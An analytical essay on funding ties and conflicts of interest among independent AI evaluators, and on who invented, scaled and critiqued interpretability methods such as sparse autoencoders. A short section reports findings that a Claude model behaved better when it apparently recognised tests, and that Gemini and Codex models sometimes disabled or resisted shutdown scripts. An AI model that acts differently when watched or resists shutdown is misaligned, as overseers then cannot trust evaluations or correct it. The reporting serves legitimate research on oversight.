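Goodfire's Series A was the first time Anthropic had invested directly in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts the sum at $1 million and says it came through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million startup fund that Menlo and Anthropic run together. Menlo describes Anthropic's Series A money as separate from the fund. It says the fund was the source of Menlo's earlier seed investment, so Anthropic had an indirect link to Goodfire from the start.

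Anthropic's $1 million was 2% of Goodfire's $50 million round. Goodfire hasn't published the valuation, but if the round bought a fifth of the company, Anthropic's share was 0.4%, or about 0.35% after the Series B. At a company valuation of $5 billion, that share would be worth roughly $18 million. That would be a good return but a trivial sum for Anthropic, which had raised more than $8 billion before it invested.

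In their announcements, neither Goodfire nor Menlo mentions a board seat, a veto or any other special right for Anthropic. The board seat went to Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo. The shareholder agreement is private, so Anthropic may have smaller rights, such as receiving financial reports. Goodfire didn't name Anthropic among its Series B investors, although its list ends with "and others".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making models understandable and steerable. The small stake fits an interest in the research better than an attempt to gain control.

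The stake could still be a problem when Goodfire examines a competitor's models. Bak-Coleman points to a rule two American heart associations use when writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could help OpenAI look for faults but couldn't give a verdict on whether OpenAI's models are safe. Goodfire's current role is already close to this, since it debugs training runs for OpenAI's researchers.

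### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire was much larger. The Information reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the startup several times in 2026 about a partnership or acquisition, and explored buying it for more than $5 billion. The talks reportedly ended without a sale, partly because Goodfire's executives preferred to have several developers as customers.

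According to Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*, the news that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire came out on 16 November, the same day OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors. Goodfire had thus recently discussed a sale with the company whose models it was about to examine.

A possible sale can matter more than a contract, since $5 billion equals a thousand $5 million contracts. Anyone at Goodfire who owns shares and thinks the talks might resume has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. But Goodfire's executives passed up the sale, at least partly to keep several customers. A company with ten customers can afford to lose one, but if most of them are frontier labs, a harsh public report about one lab might put off the others.

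### Donations from lab employees

In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's independence policy. The employees gave from their personal holdings and did not restrict how Transluce could use the money, and neither company gave anything.

Most of this money comes from people who work for a competitor of OpenAI. If it influenced Transluce at all, it might make the report on the OpenAI pilot too harsh as easily as too lenient. The problem would be more obvious if Transluce assessed Anthropic.

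To safeguard its independence, Transluce publishes the two percentages every year and refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. With each evaluation, it must also disclose any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either, so Transluce's report on OpenAI should mention both groups of donors.

Transluce also bars staff from evaluating a developer's systems while they work for that developer or while they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. Staff must report other potential conflicts, and Transluce can then take them off the evaluation or supervise them more closely. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers or other assets whose value depends directly on them.

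These rules are stricter than many charities', but the percentages don't show how many people gave. If one person gave the whole 32%, Transluce would have a strong reason to keep that person happy. If 50 people gave it in equal parts, losing any one of them would reduce revenue by less than 1%.

The definition of an employee also covers only people who worked for a developer when they donated. An engineer who left Anthropic in May, sold some shares and gave Transluce the proceeds in June wouldn't count, and neither would most foundations that hold Anthropic shares. The 38% is therefore a minimum for money that originally came from the labs.

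Transluce's income could also rise and fall with Anthropic's share price even though Transluce owns no shares. Suppose the price doubles, Anthropic's employees give twice as much, and everyone else gives the same as before. Their part of Transluce's revenue would rise from 32% to

64 / (64 + 68) = 48%

Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

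### Softer findings and safer topics

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety groups funded by Anthropic's wealth become less able to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if Anthropic is currently behaving well. Like most criticism of these ties, the essay doesn't accuse anyone of taking bribes. It compares the groups to an institute that tests a drug company's products with the company's money. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute is less able to say that a drug doesn't work.

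The essay also describes a selection effect, which can steer a field without changing any findings. Suppose funders support 50 groups that help labs make their models safer and 50 that campaign for limits on the labs. Each year they renew 90% of the grants for technical help and 70% of the grants for campaigning. After five years, about 30 technical groups and 8 campaigning groups are left. The field now looks much friendlier to the labs, even though every group wrote what it believed.

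Interpretability may be especially exposed to this effect because labs like research that gives them better tools and seldom leads to demands that they stop doing something. But the labs' enthusiasm can't fully explain why Goodfire and Transluce work on interpretability, since both set out to do so before most of this money arrived.

### Foundations with Anthropic shares

A related charge is that the foundations paying for outside evaluation own part of Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's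 Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

Bass (2026) made the accusation most bluntly, in a post on X. Bass wrote that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, held the shares, put their value at more than $7.7 billion, and concluded that METR, which receives money from groups the foundation supports, was "on Anthropic's payroll". The figures are Bass's own. The conclusion goes too far, because METR takes no money from frontier labs, and Good Ventures is separate from Anthropic even if it owns shares in the company.

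The weaker claim, that evaluators' funders get richer when Anthropic does well, is harder to dismiss, and it applies to some of the organisations in the table. For example, Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient Giving, which gave Apollo its first large grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how the next wave of such grants depends on AI companies going public.

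Still, an evaluator would gain very little by protecting the share price. Suppose a damning report lowers Anthropic's price by 1%, and a foundation that holds only Anthropic shares cuts all its grants by 1%. An evaluator with a $10 million grant would lose $100,000. If the foundation disliked the report enough to end the grant, the evaluator would lose all $10 million. The funder's opinions therefore matter far more than its investments. Moskovitz has said that AI is moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which doesn't fit the accusation.

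### Jobs and friendships

Staff can have conflicts of interest that don't show up in an organisation's income. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly criticises the free movement of people between AI companies, the charities that fund evaluators and the evaluators themselves. For example, one member of METR's board was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. OpenAI chose both organisations as assessors, and the reason for having several is that they might disagree.

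Bak-Coleman's follow-up gives more specific cases. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but the form it used covered only current employment, so the answer there was "No". A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Transluce's policy doesn't automatically exclude people for past consulting. Some scientific journals address this simply by asking authors about past competing interests, and *PNAS* covers the previous 48 months.

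Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has noted that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that some lab employees work in the same building. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that people in the field respond that it has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to judging models. Their expertise is a good reason to let former lab employees take part, but a weaker reason to let them write the conclusions, since outsiders could review those.

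### Who else would pay

One requirement Anthropic sets for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that they hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. This wouldn't exclude Goodfire from assessing Anthropic, because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire rather than the other way round.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard it is to find neutral funding. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years. By comparison, unrestricted donations from a lab's employees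 seem to pose little threat to an organisation's independence.

A law could solve part of the problem. Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's AI safety law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The audit is no longer voluntary, but the developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work. A pooled fund would work better if every lab had to contribute and a third party assigned the evaluators, because labs couldn't then choose lenient evaluators or drop strict ones.

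Defenders of the current system also argue that readers can allow for conflicts if the organisations publish them. Transluce's percentages and METR's statements about what companies removed from its reports both help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for instance, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But disclosure mainly helps readers know when to be suspicious. A reader who knows that 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees can't work out how much to adjust a finding about Claude, or in which direction.

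### No documented case of a changed finding

There is no publicly documented case of a funder or investor changing a finding by Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo or EleutherAI. Bak-Coleman says his criticism is about the structure of the field and how far the public can trust it, and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

Some published work suggests independence. Goodfire published Cammarata's essay against superposition while Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to develop the idea, was one of its investors. Apollo's findings on an early Claude Opus 4 and Transluce's on o3 were also unflattering to the labs that built those models. These examples show that the organisations can publish unwelcome results, but not that they publish all of them. A lab may also be more willing to tolerate criticism of a fault it can fix than a finding that it should delay a release.

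The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that funders have no influence. Drafts and grant negotiations are private, and nobody reports the projects they decided not to propose. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers can't see whether the company asked for changes. Evaluators could easily fix this by listing every change a lab or funder requested and whether they made it.

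Another way to detect such influence is to compare large numbers of studies, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. They found that trials sponsored by the manufacturer tend to give more favourable results. A similar study of AI would compare how evaluators with different funders judged the same models, but there aren't enough outside evaluations for that yet. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had done 68% of them themselves. Many of the remaining 166 or so came from the same few evaluators, whose money comes from a small group of recurring funders.

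## Who invents, scales and tests: tracing methods and people

Developers run most of the evaluations in their own system cards, but interpretability methods come from more varied sources. Papers list dates and affiliations, so anyone can trace a method from its first version to the people who scaled it, turned it into usable software and found its faults. The sparse autoencoder has the longest such record.

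### From a toy dataset to GPT-4

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse dictionaries in 1997 to study the visual cortex, and in 2021 Olshausen, Yann LeCun and two colleagues applied them to transformers. In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* described how networks could represent more features than they have neurons, which gave researchers a reason to try to separate those features.

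Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the startup Conjecture, tried a very simple autoencoder in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from features they had chosen and checked whether the autoencoder found them again. It did, though the method struggled on real models. Conjecture's code was private, so other researchers rewrote it and put their version online. They mention in their post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had also repeated the experiment. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out.

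Two papers on real language models followed within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in September. Four of its five authors listed affiliations: EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Two of the five had grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 4 October, with 24 authors, all at Anthropic. They credited the outside researchers with investigating the approach independently and described their own autoencoder as similar to Sharkey's.

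| Work | Model studied | Features in the dictionary | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | About 1,000 in the main test | Up to 50 million activations |
| Anthropic, October 2023 | A model with a single layer | Up to 131,072 | 8 billion activations |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |

The outsiders, Cunningham and colleagues, studied more realistic models than Anthropic did, while Anthropic used at least 160 times as much data. Cunningham's group had help from people at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They scored their features with a method from OpenAI, paid for the scoring with OpenAI credits, and discussed their experiments with the team behind the method. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on a draft of theirs. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing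 through EleutherAI, but the project didn't need much, because a training run took less than an hour on one chip.

By 2024, the computing needed to train autoencoders had become a barrier for researchers outside industry. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. They released their code and some autoencoders for open models, but outsiders can't run new tests on the GPT-4 features because they don't have the model's activations. In August, DeepMind went further with *Gemma Scope*, publishing autoencoders for every layer of two open models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed in the paper that the cost of training a full set was holding back research outside industry. Neuronpedia hosted the demonstration, and researchers could load such autoencoders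 with SAELens.

### Who found the limits

Cunningham and colleagues reported some of the problems themselves. When they replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this was a large loss of information.

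They also noticed something that became important two years later. An autoencoder's training minimises

loss = rebuilding error + α × total feature activity

where a larger α forces the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time. If activations had one correct decomposition, one might expect the error to fall quickly until the autoencoder was using the right number of features, and only slowly after that. The team varied α and found a smooth curve with no such bend. They took this as some evidence against a single correct answer, and said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

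Other researchers did many of those experiments. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) came from researchers at the training programme LASR Labs, two universities, MATS and Decode Research. It examines what happens when a broad feature splits into narrower ones. A feature for Texas, for example, might stay at zero on the word "Dallas" because a separate feature for Dallas activates instead. Anyone using the Texas feature to detect references to Texas would then miss an obvious case.

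In January 2025 *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that common quality measures were similar for trained and untrained networks. EleutherAI published its experiment with different seeds the same year. Sharkey, who had helped start this line of research, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda helped write *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a 2025 conference paper in ML Anthology's publication list for Joseph Isaac Bloom. The list also includes SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders. Its authors include Bloom, Johnny Lin and others connected with Decode, along with Nanda and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind.

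The harshest verdict on sparse autoencoders came from a lab, Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, its interpretability team wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on the method and had measured its progress badly. It had tried to lower the reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be. Most results on practical tests were poor. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. It decided to put less work into them because it thought the field's investment was out of proportion to the results.

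In these examples, people outside the labs mostly asked whether the features were real, while DeepMind asked whether they were useful. Testing usefulness depends more on having good alternatives to compare against than on having a frontier model, so outsiders could have done it too. Rosser and Lee later did so in their study of training data.

The research continued after both kinds of result. DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope three weeks after its post. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work that uses autoencoders to search documents, remove knowledge from models and strengthen refusals.

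### Two shorter histories

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. They derive from LatentQA, a method that Bauer and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Pan and others. *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, lists at least six affiliations. Two of its authors, Kit Fraser-Taliente and Subhash Kantamneni, went on to lead Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into pieces, comes from a much smaller group of authors.

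| | Sparse autoencoders | Activation oracles | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Conjecture, 2022 | Pan and others, 2024 | Apollo Research, January 2025 |
| Larger models | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2024 | Transluce, August 2026 | Goodfire and MATS, 2026 (67 million parameters) |
| Tools for others | Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire, DeepMind | Oracles for open models; test set from Bauer's team | Code from Apollo and Goodfire |
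| Main limits found by | Small organisations, universities and DeepMind | Teams that Nanda supervised or joined | Mostly the inventors |

The usual roles were partly reversed with oracles. A nonprofit ran the method on a trillion-parameter model, and a DeepMind researcher helped to show that oracles often paraphrase the text when they are supposed to reveal more than it says. Bauer and colleagues expect the biggest improvements to come from a better training task that needs no human labels, and a small organisation could find one as easily as a lab.

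The last column is a reason to be cautious about parameter decomposition. Its inventors have been open about its problems, but hardly anyone else has published a serious attempt to show where it fails. Sparse autoencoders looked worse in their third year than in their second, after many more people had tested them.

Three histories can't show who usually invents, scales and tests methods. These three are easy to trace because the methods are well known, their records are public, and independent organisations played a large part in each. Attribution graphs, the method behind the Dallas example, have a different history, since Anthropic developed them on its own model and Neuronpedia helped to distribute them. The three histories also leave out work that labs never published and most of what independents abandoned, such as the theory of interpretability that Apollo tried to invent in its first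 year.

The dates also don't show what would have happened without a given group. Anthropic's paper came out so soon after Cunningham's that Anthropic would almost certainly have published it anyway. It's less clear that Anthropic would have done so without Conjecture's report, because Bricken knew the report well and Anthropic had tried other approaches before settling on the one in its paper. For example, its researchers had trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things.

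### Where researchers went

Authors change employers often enough that an affiliation may be out of date within months. The table lists some of the people in these histories.

| Researcher | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tom McGrath | Google DeepMind | Goodfire |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Goodfire |
| Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun | Conjecture, then Apollo Research | Goodfire |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
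| Curt Tigges | Decode Research | Goodfire |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | METR |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Leo Gao | EleutherAI | OpenAI |
| Arthur Conmy | Grant-funded research | Google DeepMind |
| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo Research | Google DeepMind |
| Joseph Bloom | Grants, then Decode Research | UK AI Security Institute |

Cammarata, Saunders, Wu and Gao were four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper on using GPT-4 to explain neurons, from which Cunningham's team borrowed its scoring method. Two of the four later worked at independent organisations, one at a rival lab, and one was still at OpenAI at the end of 2025. Two author lists show Chughtai's move. He was at Apollo in January 2025, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists him as a co-author of the DeepMind team's post that December.

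People moved in both directions between labs and independents, but most moves were to better-funded organisations. Six of these researchers ended up at Goodfire, which has venture capital, and four at frontier labs. EleutherAI, Decode and Apollo's interpretability team, which relied mainly on grants, all lost people. Saunders is the only person in the table whose last listed move was to a nonprofit. The table includes only people prominent enough to trace, so it can't show how often researchers leave, and it misses everyone who left the field.

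### How DeepMind sees the division

Google DeepMind argued in its post that the whole field should change direction. Its team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. It starts with the simplest method that might work, and it checks after about two weeks whether open-ended exploration has produced anything useful.

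The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern of activity linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Any graduate student could have done the calculation, but only Anthropic had access to Sonnet's activations.

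DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script because its instructions conflicted, and that adding one clear sentence about priorities stopped this behaviour. Later, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that sentence. The DeepMind team could only speculate about the reason, because those models are closed to outsiders, including competing frontier labs.

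In the post, DeepMind's team advises researchers to follow their comparative advantage. It says that frontier models, training data and computing power influence which projects it takes on, and that some projects suit it better than they suit outsiders. The team doesn't say which projects outsiders should take instead. It recommends the same practical approach to everyone and points out that simple methods need less computing and engineering.

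In economics, comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up to do a task, so it can justify a division of labour even when one party is better at everything. Suppose a lab team can finish eight audits of the lab's models or four studies of open models in a year, while an independent team can finish one audit or two studies. The lab gives up two audits for each study and the independent team gives up only half an audit, so the independents should do the studies. If the lab then gives them better access and they can finish six audits a year, they give up three audits for each study, so they should do the audits instead. What an independent organisation should do therefore depends partly on access that the labs control. In this calculation, an outsider's audit is also worth no more than the lab's own, which someone who distrusts the lab wouldn't accept.

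The replies don't split neatly by employer. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works, without knowing when it might stop working. Gao argued that a method researchers understand is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to show signs of failing before it does. Gao called parameter decomposition promising, so one of its warmer endorsements came from a lab researcher. A commenter answered that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that features of real networks, such as parts that compensate when researchers disable others, are obstacles to even a partial understanding.

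David Bau, who runs a research group at Northeastern University, objected in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that DeepMind's approach leaves too little room for curiosity. He compared the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when artisans were making useful spectacles and Galileo pointed lenses at the sky with no practical purpose. A reader replied that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he hoped to help settle the great debates of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage on Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The correction brings the two sides closer, since DeepMind's team also wants exploration to end in a prediction that can fail. The team accepts that some of the field should do open-ended science and says its own members disagree about how much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the approach more sharply, arguing that if every project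 has to beat methods that don't look inside the model, only research that wins that contest will survive, whether or not it explains anything.

Transluce took a position between the two in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which proposed training an AI assistant that has to understand a model thoroughly to give answers that people can check. DeepMind had acknowledged that people outside the lab, including Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt, argued for parts of the practical approach before it did.

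### One paper, 29 authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) shows how mixed the affiliations on a single project can be. Of its 29 authors, five listed a frontier lab, eight or nine a university, and at least 15 a small organisation or programme outside both. The two lead authors and four others were at Apollo. The final version appeared in a journal that September, by which time two of its authors, Sharkey and Bushnaq, had moved to Goodfire.

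Independents therefore led the writing of the field's best-known list of unsolved problems, and lab researchers put their names to it. But writing a review requires time and knowledge, not access to a frontier model. The list also didn't commit anyone to working on the problems, and DeepMind's team announced its change of direction less than a year later.

Larger counts of papers could be more representative if they had a category for independent organisations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares academic and corporate research on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025.

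| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Corporate | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

Universities published more than twice as many papers as companies, but other researchers cited the average corporate paper over three times as often. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) used a language model to sort institutions, with instructions to classify startups and private organisations as industry and research institutes as academia. Goodfire would be classified as industry, like Google, and EleutherAI could be classified as either. Neither study is specifically about interpretability, so the share of interpretability papers that comes from independent organisations remains unknown.

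### Gap-fillers, competitors, contractors or trainees

People describe the independents' relationship with the labs in four ways, and each would leave different traces in these histories.

If independents mainly fill gaps, they should be doing useful work that labs neglect. Parameter decomposition fits this description well, because its developers kept working on toy networks for two years while no lab published a comparable effort. SAELens and the early Neuronpedia also fit well, as tools that grant recipients built because researchers needed them. Testing sparse autoencoders fits only partly, because DeepMind published its own disappointing results and took part in some of the outsiders' work.

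Frontier labs and independent organisations duplicated some work in 2023, but they also cooperated in ways competitors normally wouldn't, such as commenting on the other side's draft or supplying credits for its experiments. Conjecture, a startup, was unusual in keeping its code private. The rivalry is clearer in hiring, where Goodfire has attracted senior people from two frontier labs. It may grow now that Goodfire also keeps some of its training methods private.

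Labs seem more inclined to bring in outsiders to apply or distribute a method than to invent one. There is no sign that a lab commissioned the first version of any of these methods, so the idea that independents are contractors explains little about how the methods began. It fits later work better. Decode prepared millions of pages for DeepMind's autoencoders, though with charitable money, and Goodfire is now debugging training runs for OpenAI.

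In the fourth account, independent research is a training ground for the labs. Conmy, Gao and Chughtai fit this account, as do the grant recipients whom the Long-Term Future Fund believed Anthropic had hired. It doesn't fit McGrath or Cammarata, who were already well known for their work at labs when they joined Goodfire, or Sharkey, who has worked at three independent organisations in a row.

The role of independent organisations in filling gaps left by frontier labs and universities best explains the methods, while their role in training researchers explains much about the people. Both roles apply to Bloom, who built SAELens on grants and then left for a government institute.
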